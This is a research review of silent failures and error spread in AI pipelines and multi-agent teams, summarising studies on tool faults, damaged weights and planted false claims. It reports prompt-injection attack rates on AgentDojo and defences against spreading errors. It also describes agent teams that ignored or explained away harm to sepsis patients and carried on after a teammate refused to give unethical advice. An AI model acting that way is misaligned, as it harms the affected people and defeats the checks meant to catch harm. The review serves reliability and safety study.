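A *silent failure* is a wrong result that arrives without an error message or other warning. Zhou and colleagues counted a failure as silent if the team carried on after the fault, with no immediate rejection or stop, and later failed the task. About two thirds of the failures (8,335) have complete detection records, and 20.7% of those were silent.

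| Fault | Silent share of failures |
|---|---|
| Evidence with parts missing | 76.2% |
| Evidence with altered content | 26.3% |
| Out-of-date evidence | 10.0% |
| Request to the worker lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence lost or too late | 0% |

Software can easily detect a message that never arrives, because the next agent is left waiting. But if a message arrives with parts missing, the next agent reads it and carries on, because it still looks like a message.

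The flat layout mostly removed failures that gave a signal. Among matched runs with complete records, it cut the failure rate from 94.6% in the sequential layout to 32.1%. Silent failures fell only from 17.6% of runs to 16.6%, so they made up about half of the remaining failures. An operator counting alarms would have seen them drop by about 80% and might have overestimated how much safer the team had become.

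Agents that use tools have the same weakness. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested agents running on six models from the Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families, and they flagged only 59% of plausible wrong values from their tools. The agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the tool call had succeeded, so some of the 59% may be false alarms. Two of the models were also instructed to check every result, which made no difference to detection. Models that reasoned before answering changed their plans more often after a fault than counterparts that did not, but they noticed fewer faults and recovered no more often.

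Kraishan's experiment also shows why a fault test needs repeated runs without faults. After a plausible wrong value, 60.4% of runs left the simulated environment in the same state as a fault-free run. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so the wrong value had no clear effect on the final state. Without that comparison, the fault could have been blamed for the 39.6% of runs that ended differently. The wrong value could still have affected what the agent told the user, which this measure does not cover.

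Many silent failures start where components connect. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) confirmed 91 of them in 15 scientific tools that agents use. They traced 52 to the interface through which software reaches a database and 25 to the code that connects this interface to the agent. In their example, an interface returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and the agent presents them as the full set. Testing the database alone would find all 10,000. Singh and colleagues wrote their tests to trigger failures they already suspected, so the total does not measure how common they are.

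A workflow can fail even when no single step is wrong. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) gives the example of an agent that books a trip on a budget of €1,500. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget. Passing a test can also hide a fault that the test does not cover. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 runs of agents on security-related tasks and confirmed 170 silent failures, in which passing unit tests concealed a security problem.

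A language model can also turn an error into something that looks like a normal result. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a personal assistant system in which a logging bug saved an error page where news should have been. A later model turned that page into a report about a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face that had not happened, and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest. All 4,286 of the system's unit tests passed. Over eight weeks Wu recorded 22 silent incidents, which lasted between 13 hours and 60 days, and a person reading the output caught about 70% of them. The automatic checks did poorly partly because Wu included only incidents with a period when every check showed no problem.

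Anthropic had a similar failure with its programming assistant, Claude Code. In March 2026, it changed the assistant to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour away. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a bug also cleared it on every later turn, so the assistant kept losing the reasoning behind its choices. The change passed code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and the company took 15 days to fix the bug. The model itself was unaffected, so testing it alone would not have found the bug.

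A system's ability to recover from errors can hide a fault, because a test that grades only final answers gives a recovered error the same score as no error. InfoQ (2025) reports that a routing error in 2025 affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Willison's blog post *Anthropic* quotes the company's explanation that its evaluations missed the problems partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes".

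### Correct format, poor evidence

Pipelines often check that each stage's output has the right format so that the next program can read it. Rahman (2026), in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, tested how well this check reflects the quality of the evidence. The pipeline used the model GLM-5.2 to process 60 cases based on consumer complaints about financial companies. One stage made a decision, the next audited it, and the last, escalation, responded to any problem found. Each case had four versions of the evidence: the original, a condensed version, one with parts missing, and one with conflicting information added.

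The table shows the share of outputs with a valid format at each stage. The last two columns count the cases that passed all three format checks and the cases that succeeded, based on Rahman's classification of the outcomes.

| Evidence | Decision | Audit | Escalation | All three valid | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51% | 52% | 42% | 17 of 60 | 17 of 60 |
| Condensed | 85% | 80% | 72% | 31 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
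| Parts missing | 58% | 68% | 53% | 14 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Conflicting | 79% | 88% | 63% | 29 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

Condensing the evidence nearly doubled the number of cases that passed every format check, so someone who monitored only the format would have concluded that it improved the pipeline. By Rahman's measure of success, however, all of those cases failed. Rahman suggests that outputs may be easier to format when there is less information to express, but did not test this. The results with the original evidence were also poor, which left plenty of room for improvement.

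With the original evidence, 28% of cases passed all three checks, compared with about 11% expected if the three stages had failed independently. The failures must have fallen on the same cases more often than they would have by chance.

An output counted as successful if it had a valid format and the model itself gave a positive judgement of validity. With the original evidence, every correctly formatted output included a positive judgement. With damaged evidence none did, which explains the zeros in the last column. The experiment shows that a format check passes outputs in which the model itself reports a problem. It does not show that the model's decisions were wrong, because withholding a positive judgement may have been correct, and no independent person checked.

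Among correctly formatted outputs, the audit stage flagged damaged evidence in all 141 cases, but the escalation stage recovered none of its 112 cases. Rahman ran the pipeline only once, with a single model, and did not test whether retrieving the missing evidence or asking a person would have helped.

### One damaged weight

A fault can also be in one of the model's *weights*, the numbers set during training. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, imitated memory errors by choosing one weight at random and flipping two of the bits that store it, because the memory of modern graphics processors can correct a single flipped bit. The damage lasted for the whole run, so it could affect every step. They did 6,814 runs on 218 tasks, including runs without faults, using Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.8-27B and Granite4.1-30B.

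Earlier studies of such faults mostly examined only the model's output and would have counted a malformed tool call as a failure. Agents can detect that a call has failed and try again. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of multi-turn tasks, the two Qwen models still completed the task after about 25% of these errors, and Granite after 3.3%. Testing the model alone would therefore have overestimated the harm. However, 61.4% of Qwen3.8's calls were malformed in the runs with faults, and the paper gives no rate for runs without faults, so it is unclear how many of these errors the damaged weights caused.

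No agent recovered when the model repeated a single token until it reached its output limit. The benchmark ends a run if a turn contains no action, so the agents could not try again. Across the three benchmarks, faults made the main model generate 38.0% more text, and the runs with these repetitions accounted for 96.0% of the increase.

AgentDojo also measures security. It plants an attacker's instructions in the text an agent reads, and an attack succeeds if the agent carries them out. On average, damaged weights barely changed the attack success rate, which went from 32.7% to 32.5% for Qwen3.6, from 2.6% to 3.0% for Qwen3.8, and from 51.3% to 49.7% for Granite.

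Rubey and colleagues then ran the whole benchmark on one damaged version of Qwen3.6 in which an attack had succeeded. One of the benchmark's task suites is set in Slack, a workplace chat program.

| Measure | Undamaged | With the selected fault |
|---|---|---|
| User's task completed, all suites | 56% | 58% |
| Attack success, all suites | 31% | 43% |
| Attack success, Slack suite | 57% | 92% |

The fault in this version would not have shown up in a test of ordinary performance, and probably not in a security test averaged over many faults. Suppose one fault in ten raises attack success by 12 points across the benchmark, as this one did, and the rest have no effect. The average then rises by only 1.2 points, less than the change for Granite. If one fault in a hundred is this bad, the average rises by 0.12 points. Faults that make attacks less successful would lower the average further.

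The design of the main experiment also hides such a fault. Each run had a new random fault, so a fault was usually tried on only one task. A fault that would let through 92% of attacks in the Slack suite could therefore add at most one successful attack to the total, and that attack would look like the many that succeed against an undamaged model. On a real server, the same damaged weight could affect every user's requests until someone reloaded the model. Those users' risk would depend on that particular fault, whereas the experiment's average describes the risk from a randomly chosen one.

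Rubey and colleagues selected this fault after it had already let an attack through, so the result shows that such faults exist but not how common they are. They acknowledge that they need more rigorous statistics to separate the effects of faults from ordinary variation between runs. In a different benchmark, which tests whether agents take harmful actions under pressure, the average rate rose from 33.3% to 42.2% for Qwen3.6 but fell slightly for the other two models.

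### Incidents in production

Fault injection shows what a chosen fault does, but not which faults occur in practice. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, collected 150 incidents and sorted them into 23 types of failure. In one incident, a scheduled job rebuilt a company's document index with a new *embedding model*, which turns text into numbers so that a retriever can compare meanings. The retriever still used the old model for users' questions, so it began to return irrelevant documents. The answers remained fluent, and nobody investigated until a user complained nine days later. Each embedding model would have passed a test by itself, because the fault lay in using them together.

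Silent failures made up 51% of the incidents and took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. In 34% of the incidents, a failure in one component grew as it passed through others.

These percentages depend on how Paul and Nandy chose the incidents. They took 97 from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from a few companies. Each incident had to involve at least two interacting AI components, have a documented cause, and either affect users or alert an on-call engineer. The collection therefore leaves out faults that a system absorbed, which makes coupled systems look more fragile than they are. It also leaves out silent failures that nobody has found yet, which makes silent failures look rarer and quicker to detect than they are.

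At least one incident also can't have happened quite as described. A threshold supposedly changed from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001 when passed between Python and TypeScript programs, which made an exact equality test fail. But both languages normally store these two values as the same number.

Paul and Nandy also measured the effects of several safeguards. A *circuit breaker* stops calls to a component after repeated failures and supplies a fallback response instead. It reduced the average number of other components a fault spread to from 3.8 to 0.4, or by 89%. *Isolation* gives each component its own memory, connections and share of any usage limits. It reduced the proportion of simultaneous requests that a fault affected from 78% to 28%, a relative reduction of 64%.

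Both figures come from one test system built for the study, not from the 150 incidents. The system had six components and used the older models GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. Paul and Nandy injected one fault for each of the 23 types and ran each fault 100 times with and without each safeguard, so the measurements are fairly precise for that system but may not apply to others. They report that no single safeguard deals with more than 40% of the failure types. If circuit breakers had no effect on the rest, the average over all types could hardly fall by 89%, so that figure probably covers only the faults that circuit breakers suit.

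Systems with three or more safeguards recovered in an average of 8.4 minutes, compared with 28.7 minutes for systems with only basic monitoring. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that the comparison is weak because many teams already retry failed calls automatically.

A circuit breaker that counts error messages would also miss most silent failures. Paul and Nandy therefore recommend monitoring output quality as well, such as the relevance of retrieved documents. Even that might not help the refund shop, because an old draft of the refund policy is highly relevant to a refund request.

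## How far does one error spread through a team of AI agents?

A pipeline usually handles each request once, in a fixed order. Agents in a team may read one another's messages over many rounds, so a false claim can return to the agent that first made it, apparently supported by another agent. If the refund shop's models could exchange messages about a case, the deciding model might repeat the $5,000 limit, and the summariser might treat that as confirmation of its own summary.

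### Repeating a claim and relying on it

To measure spread, researchers need a rule for when an agent has taken on an error. Xie and colleagues use an epidemic model, which predicts that a claim spreads if βρ(*A*) > δ. They say that an agent *adopts* a false claim if its output asserts the claim or depends on it, but not if it mentions the claim only to reject it. For example, an agent that writes "approve, the amount is within the limit" has adopted the $5,000 limit without stating it.

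Ignoring this distinction can produce a false finding. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which three agents planned a trip and one agent's instructions named the wrong destination. A judge model found that the agents' outputs contradicted 28.9% of the facts it checked when they exchanged no messages, and 55.4% when each agent saw everything the others wrote. An earlier version of the study had described a similar rise as contamination.

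Three models from different companies then labelled whether each output asserted a wrong value itself or attributed it to someone else. Counting only assertions, the share of wrong facts changed by −2.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4.6 to +0.4. Of 50 outputs from the other two agents, 49 attributed the wrong destination to a colleague or another source, and none asserted it. Rodrigues withdrew the contamination claim. No person has checked the labels yet. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and had instructions to flag discrepancies, which encourages them to attribute wrong values rather than assert them. With agents running on Llama 3.3 70B, 2 of 40 such outputs asserted the wrong destination.

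### From one agent to the whole team

Xie and colleagues used six popular software frameworks to build teams of three or four agents. They gave the first agent a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source and tracked how many agents adopted it. In five of the frameworks, every agent had adopted the error by the end of every run. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2% of agents did. Some teams included a reviewer, but the reviewer did not reliably stop the spread.

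They planted this notice in the first agent's system instructions, which models generally treat as authoritative. The experiment therefore shows what happens once one agent is already convinced. When they inserted a false claim as an ordinary message, it reached the final result in fewer than 12% of runs, except with the framework MetaGPT on mathematical problems, where it did so in 46.7%. Claims that an attacker had disguised reached the final result in most runs, though in only 42% with the framework CrewAI.

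How far an error spread also depended heavily on where it started. In two frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI, a central agent, or hub, passes work to the others and collects their results. An error that started at the hub reached 100% of the team in both. When it started at an outer agent, the rate was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. If these are shares of agents, the outer agent must often have failed to adopt the error, because one agent is 25% of a team of four. Part of the difference may therefore come from whether the first agent adopted the error rather than how the error spread afterwards.

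An error in something all the agents read can reach every agent, whatever the team's layout. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, inserted factual errors into either the input that the agents shared or the input of one agent. They tested three Qwen models, with 9 billion to 122 billion parameters, in six team layouts, on questions that required several documents. Averaged over the layouts, the shared error lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while the error at one agent lowered it by about 2 to 4 points. The shared error is a common-cause failure, since no agent has a correct copy of the input to correct the others with.

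The small loss of 2 to 4 points can't be compared directly with the near-total spread that Xie and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. A team can answer correctly even when some of its agents adopt an error. An error also can't lower the score on a question the team would have got wrong anyway, and these teams got many wrong. In one layout where every agent could reach every other, Qwen2.5-14B started at 38% accuracy and fell to 8% with the shared error.

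### Testing the threshold

Xie and colleagues ran each team layout 20 times, with five agents and five rounds per run, to estimate β, the chance that one agent passes on a claim, and δ, the chance that an agent drops it. They used a meaningless codeword in place of a false claim. The layouts determine the values of ρ(*A*) below.

| Layout | β | δ | ρ(*A*) | βρ(*A*) | Agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
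| Hub with four outer agents | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 1.34 | 100% |
| Every agent reads every other | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.48 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 92% |

The threshold correctly predicts spread in the first two layouts but wrongly predicts that the codeword dies out in the chain, because βρ(*A*) is 0 in any pipeline without loops. When the researchers added some backward links to the chain, which can only raise ρ(*A*), the codeword reached fewer agents (82%). With 20 runs, the drop could be due to chance.

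The two correct predictions are weak evidence for the threshold, because neither layout was close to it. When every agent reads every other, the claim should spread if β exceeds 0.025/4, or about 0.006, and the fitted value was 59 times that threshold. The method also favoured spread. Agents have no reason to doubt a codeword, and an agent counted as infected as soon as the codeword appeared in its output, so the experiment measured repetition rather than adoption. Once the codeword had reached all five agents, the researchers counted them all as infected for the rest of the run, which pushes the estimate of δ towards zero.

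The runs with disguised false claims gave less precise estimates, but these also put δ at 0.02 or below. With CrewAI, β was 0.22 and δ was 0.02, so βρ(*A*) for a hub with three outer agents is about 0.38, or 19 times δ. The claim still reached the final result in only 42% of runs, so being far above the threshold does not mean that a claim will usually succeed.

The model also assumes that every colleague who repeats a claim has a separate and equal chance of convincing the reader. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, tested this by telling a language model how many of its ten peers had accepted a forecast of the next day's temperature. The language model's chance of accepting the forecast followed an S-shaped curve, so the first few endorsements had little effect and the next few had a large one. For a plausible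 forecast from expert peers, the chance reached 50% at three endorsements. If each endorsement worked independently, a single one would convince the language model 21% of the time, but on an S-shaped curve it convinces it less often.

A test that plants an error in only one agent could miss the danger, because a claim that dies out when one agent starts with it may take over when several agents make the same mistake. Such shared mistakes are likely if the agents share a base model. In simulated groups of 30 agents, Banerjee and Moghaddas found that a claim near the tipping point reached 67% of agents when linked agents tended to share neighbours, but 43% when links were mostly random. Once everyone held a belief, the group kept it even after the researchers removed the permanent believers that had started it. The study used small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B, which could only answer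 "adopt" or "decline", so claims may spread differently among agents that can ask questions or look things up.

### Checking messages between agents

Xie and colleagues also built a defence that checks messages between agents. It splits each message into single claims, compares them with a record of confirmed ones, and returns contradicted claims to the sender for rewriting. Its fast setting labels uncertain claims as unverified, the balanced setting checks those from influential agents, and the strict setting checks them all.

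The table gives averages over three frameworks and several kinds of attack. The last two columns give the cost per usable result free of the error.

| Defence | Final result free of the error | Usable and free of the error | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,700 | 92 |
| Fast setting | 89% | 88% | 21,200 | 150 |
| Balanced setting | 93% | 91% | 30,800 | 180 |
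| Strict setting | 94% | 93% | 57,600 | 218 |
| Guard that replaces whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,900 | 99 |
| Guard that checks who may act next | 76% | 16% | 13,300 | 65 |

The last two defences kept the error out of the final result mostly by preventing the team from producing a usable one, so counting only infected results makes them look better than they were.

Detecting false claims did little unless the system also blocked them. When the researchers turned off blocking in the strict setting but left the checks on, only 3.1% of final results were free of the error, compared with 2.2% with no defence. Some results were also worse than the averages in the table. In LangGraph, the fast setting kept out one kind of disguised claim in only 58% of runs. The checks relied on a knowledge base that the researchers had built themselves. If a refund shop's knowledge base included the old draft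 policy, the checks would confirm the wrong limit.

The defence may also delay a false claim without stopping it. In LangGraph, the fast setting cut β from 0.42 to 0.07 and the share of infected agents from 80% to 18%. But the fitted δ was zero, so the team was still above the threshold. The number of infected agents would grow by about 12% a round under the model's equation while the claim was rare, so a longer run might end with many more of them.

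### Harm beyond the faulty agent

Counting infected agents treats every adopted claim as equally serious. In *HARP*, Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much damage spreads. They simulated a financial service in which seven agents, all running on the older model GPT-4o-mini, specialized in jobs such as fraud detection, compliance and customer service. For each request, they compared a clean run with a perturbed run that started from the same database.

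They scored how far each agent's output deviated from the clean run, using a rule-based score and two AI judges. *Local harm* is the sum of these scores for the agents they targeted, and *global harm* is the sum for all agents that took part. Their amplification factor is global harm divided by local harm. They also rated how badly each run went, on an impact scale from 0 to 1. These are the results without a defence:

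| Perturbation | Local harm | Global harm | Amplification | Attack success | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.22 | 0.87 | 3.9 | 58% | 0.18 |
| Several agents at once | 0.74 | 1.09 | 1.5 | 69% | 0.30 |
| Information the agents share | 0.76 | 1.20 | 1.6 | 71% | 0.33 |
| Delayed, or stored in memory | 0.78 | 1.12 | 1.5 | 60% | 0.49 |

Perturbing one agent produced the highest amplification but the lowest global harm, attack success and impact, so ranking these perturbations by amplification would put the least damaging one first.

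The definition of the amplification factor explains part of this. Global harm includes local harm, so the factor can't fall below 1, even if the other agents contain the fault completely. The factor also tends to drop as more agents are targeted. If six agents each deviate by 0.2, global harm is 1.2, and the factor is 6 with one target but 2 with three, although the system behaves identically. In the experiment, the untargeted agents contributed 0.65 to global harm when one agent was targeted and 0.35 when several were. If six agents took part and "several" meant three, each untargeted agent contributed about 0.13 in the first case and 0.12 in the second, so the fault may have spread about equally in both.

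Ordinary variation between runs may also raise the ratio, because the rule-based score counts changes in wording and the formula does not subtract the differences that two clean runs would show. Because only one agent is targeted and several are untouched, most of these differences would count as spread.

One scenario shows how the amplification ratio can mislead someone comparing defences. The attack made the financial analyst report a false stock price. A defence called IntegrityGuard, which compares each agent's output with its task and its tool records, reduced amplification from 3.4 to 1.5. Global harm stayed at 0.55, and the ratio fell only because measured local harm rose from 0.16 to 0.36. Measured local harm probably rose because IntegrityGuard replaces a suspicious output with a blocking message, which differs a lot from what the agent wrote in the clean run. The defence did work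 by another measure, cutting attack success from 44% to 6%. A second defence, LlamaFirewall, reduced attack success to 30%, but amplification rose to 4.4.

The stronger defences made the service less useful. The table shows how often attacks succeeded and how often the system correctly handled ordinary requests.

| Defence | Attack success, one agent | Ordinary requests, one agent | Attack success, several agents | Ordinary requests, several agents |
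|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 100% | 69% | 98% |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 57% | 100% | 63% | 98% |
| ToolSafe | 47% | 93% | 63% | 93% |
| LlamaFirewall | 33% | 70% | 44% | 73% |
| IntegrityGuard | 25% | 67% | 12% | 60% |

IntegrityGuard stopped the most attacks, but it made the system mishandle a third or more of ordinary requests. It also raised token costs by 80% when one agent was the target. A bank would probably not accept these drawbacks for routine transfers, though it might for a few very large ones.

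### Unsafe teams without a planted error

A team can also produce a harmful result when nobody has tampered with any agent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same Claude model, which its developer had trained to behave safely. On the two software tasks, each team had a manager agent that divided the work among eight programmer agents.

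In the first task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so even a perfect program would have to treat 27 of them to reach 95%, which would bring the average cost across all patients to $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide which goal to sacrifice. In the second task, they wrote a news recommender that had to attract many views while avoiding misinformation, which was more popular than accurate news.

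In the first task, the safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught, and in the second it was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points lower the team scored than a single agent.

| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

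Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. Neither a model's capability nor its behaviour on a different task would have predicted the gap.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of it to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency to act less when others could act instead. They had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on patient records, noticed that its decisions would harm patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents, even though each team had nine agents who could have. Other agents noticed the harm but explained it away, left it to someone else, or ignored it.

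On the sepsis task, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams, averaged over the models. Adjusting for these three behaviours shrank the difference to 3.9 points, a reduction of 84%. On the news task, the same adjustment reduced the difference only from 12.4 to 10.4 points. Even the sepsis result does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers did not assign them at random. A team that gave safety less priority for some other reason might also have tested less.

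They then tried several remedies. One was a safety lead, a programmer responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. In another, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements before dividing the work. The table shows how many points each change added to the ordinary team's safety score.

| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
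| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The lead and the document together worked most reliably, although they did not close the whole gap on the news task. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the whole system did not reliably help either. The lead mainly got agents to test the program and fix the problems they found. The document hardly changed how often they did this, but it probably made their decisions more cautious from the start.

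Because the goals conflict, a team with a lower safety score usually does better on cost or views. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as the standard, but someone with other priorities might prefer the team's. The experiment does show that the same model makes a different trade-off in a team, which an operator who had tested only the single agent would not expect.

Safe behaviour by one agent may also fail to spread. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which introduced these tasks, also tested teams on writing business proposals, some of which invited illegal or harmful advice. An agent working alone produced no proposal if it refused, but when an agent in a team refused, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. Refusals explained only about 22% of the difference in ethics scores between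 single agents and teams running on Claude Opus 4.1. Among proposals that addressed the request, those from teams still scored much lower on ethics than those from single agents.

### Agents that serve different people

The agents in these teams shared a goal, but agents that share a calendar or budget may each work for a different person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each user had their own agent against a single coordinator that served everyone. The researchers tested five recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, in four settings where users competed for a limited resource. The requests were easy enough for one agent to handle, so the researchers attribute the differences between the two arrangements mainly to coordination.

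In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a budget for running AI jobs overnight. Opus 5 teams whose agents could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for a coordinator. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. A trial with four agents would not have shown most of this decline.

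In another setting, agents had to find urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams succeeded with 70% of patients and the coordinator with 85%. In 80% of the cases that the Opus 5 teams missed, some agent had all the facts by the end, so a lack of information was usually not the cause. In the clinic scenarios that both kinds of team ran, Opus 5 teams without a messaging channel succeeded more often (81.0%) than those with one (69.5%).

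In the third setting, agents placed group orders or booked trips, and one user had a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The request was sent to the ordering agent in at least 94% of runs, but that agent read it before ordering in only 47% to 67% of runs. Measuring coordination by sent messages alone would therefore have made it look much better than it was.

The remedies worked in some settings and not in others. For the shared budget, adding a lead agent improved the Claude teams at every size. For group orders, letting only a lead agent check out did little. When failed Opus 5 runs were rerun with this change, 47% honoured the request, compared with 46% when they were rerun unchanged. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the figure to 73%. At the clinic, clearer instructions about booking and following up raised the Opus 5 team's success rate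 from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%, so giving each user a separate agent does not have to produce a worse result.

### What a test of one agent leaves out

Even a perfect record of how each agent behaves alone may not be enough to predict what the group does. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment in which nine agents chose which service to use. In some groups, all nine agents received the same random number, and in others each received a different one. Both conditions used the same full set of prompts, grouped differently. In two of the models, the agents chose each service at nearly the same rate in both conditions, yet the groups' results differed markedly.

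Suppose a service can handle one agent at a time, and each of nine agents chooses it one time in nine. If they take turns, the service is always busy and never overloaded. If all nine follow the same signal, they arrive together one time in nine and leave the service idle the rest of the time. Testing one agent alone gives a rate of one in nine in both cases. To tell the cases apart, a tester has to observe several agents at once and record whether they make the same choice at the same time.

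More informative tests of single agents can improve predictions of how errors affect a team. Yu and colleagues measured how much each agent's output changed when its input contained an error, and how much one agent's output changed the next agent's input. They then combined these measurements along the links between agents to predict the effect on the team. Their predicted ranking of conditions by vulnerability correlated at 0.84 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.47 for a prediction that ignored the intermediate steps. The predicted size of the effect was only slightly more accurate, with an average error of 0.23 instead of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

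This method traces an error that is already present, so it suits cases like the wrong refund limit. It would not have predicted the failures on the sepsis task, where each programmer could do its part well but nobody tested the finished program on the supplied patient records.

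## When does adding components contain an error?

Extra components can make a system more reliable, although nine agents often did worse than one on the sepsis task. In some experiments, errors shrink as work passes from one agent to the next. In another experiment, a system completed more than a million dependent steps without a mistake, using a model that made roughly one error per thousand steps. Someone who had tested that model alone and applied the independence prediction would have expected the system to almost certainly fail. Such results are the strongest evidence against the claim that small tests underpredict harm.

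### Errors that shrink along a chain

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) ran 500 short chains of language models on ten topics, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each model received the original prompt and every earlier answer, then wrote its own. The researchers split each answer into single claims and gave it a *hallucination score* from 0 to 1, which rises as more claims lack support from reference facts or a judge model.

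In the 250 three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last, an amplification factor (last score divided by first) of 0.64. In the 250 two-agent chains, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345. Lower scores are better, but factual accuracy in the three-agent chains also dropped, from 78.9% to 76.9%, and quality ratings fell slightly.

Tracking individual claims shows how both scores can fall together. From one agent to the next, 35.2% of claims became correct and 19.4% became less wrong, while 21.3% stayed wrong and 7.3% got worse. Agents deleted another 11.4% and distorted or needlessly removed 3.8% that had been true. Deleting a doubtful claim improves the hallucination score without adding information. A single model that could retrieve documents had a worse hallucination score than the three-agent chain but higher accuracy, about 80%.

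The order of the models also inflates the improvement. In the main experiment, each model's average score matches the average for one position in the chain, which implies that GPT-5.3 always wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. The last answer may therefore be better partly because a different model wrote it. A follow-up that varied the order helps separate the effect of position from the effect of the model. GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it wrote first, and 0.326 and 0.338 in the two orders where it wrote last, which is about 0.086 lower. Chains that ended with LLaMA-3-70B scored about 0.065 lower still. The earlier answers therefore account for somewhat more than half of the improvement, and the choice of the last model accounts for the rest.

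That still leaves a real reduction, whereas the outdated notice that Xie and colleagues planted spread through nearly every team. The two experiments differ in several ways. The errors in *Hallucination Cascade* arose on their own and concerned public knowledge, so each later model could compare a claim about photosynthesis with what it had learned in training, but no model has learned a particular shop's refund limit. The later models also had the original question and answered it afresh, so each in effect reviewed the work so far. In a pipeline, a later model usually has a different job and uses the earlier output as material for that job.

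Jamshidi and colleagues included planted errors in their design but reported no separate results for them, and they did not study deliberate attacks. Their experiment therefore can't show which of these differences matters most, but it shows that passing text through more agents does not necessarily make it less reliable.

### Five ways to organise the same agents

A much larger comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), found both large gains and large losses. It tested 260 configurations, combining up to nine models with five architectures on six benchmarks. The strongest models tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are well behind the best models of late 2026.

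One architecture was a single agent. In *independent* teams, the agents worked without contact, and the system joined their outputs without comparing them. In *centralised* teams, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked the results. In *decentralised* teams, the agents debated with one another. *Hybrid* teams had an orchestrator and some direct messages between agents. Every architecture had the same prompts, tools and total computing budget, so the members of a team had to share the budget that a single agent had to itself.

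The table gives each team's success rate relative to the single agent's. A change of +80.8%, for example, means the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Workplace tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
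| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

On the sixth benchmark, a set of command-line tasks, independent teams did 1.7% better than a single agent and centralised teams did 19.2% worse. Each configuration had only 20 tasks on this benchmark and on the software benchmark, so small differences there mean little.

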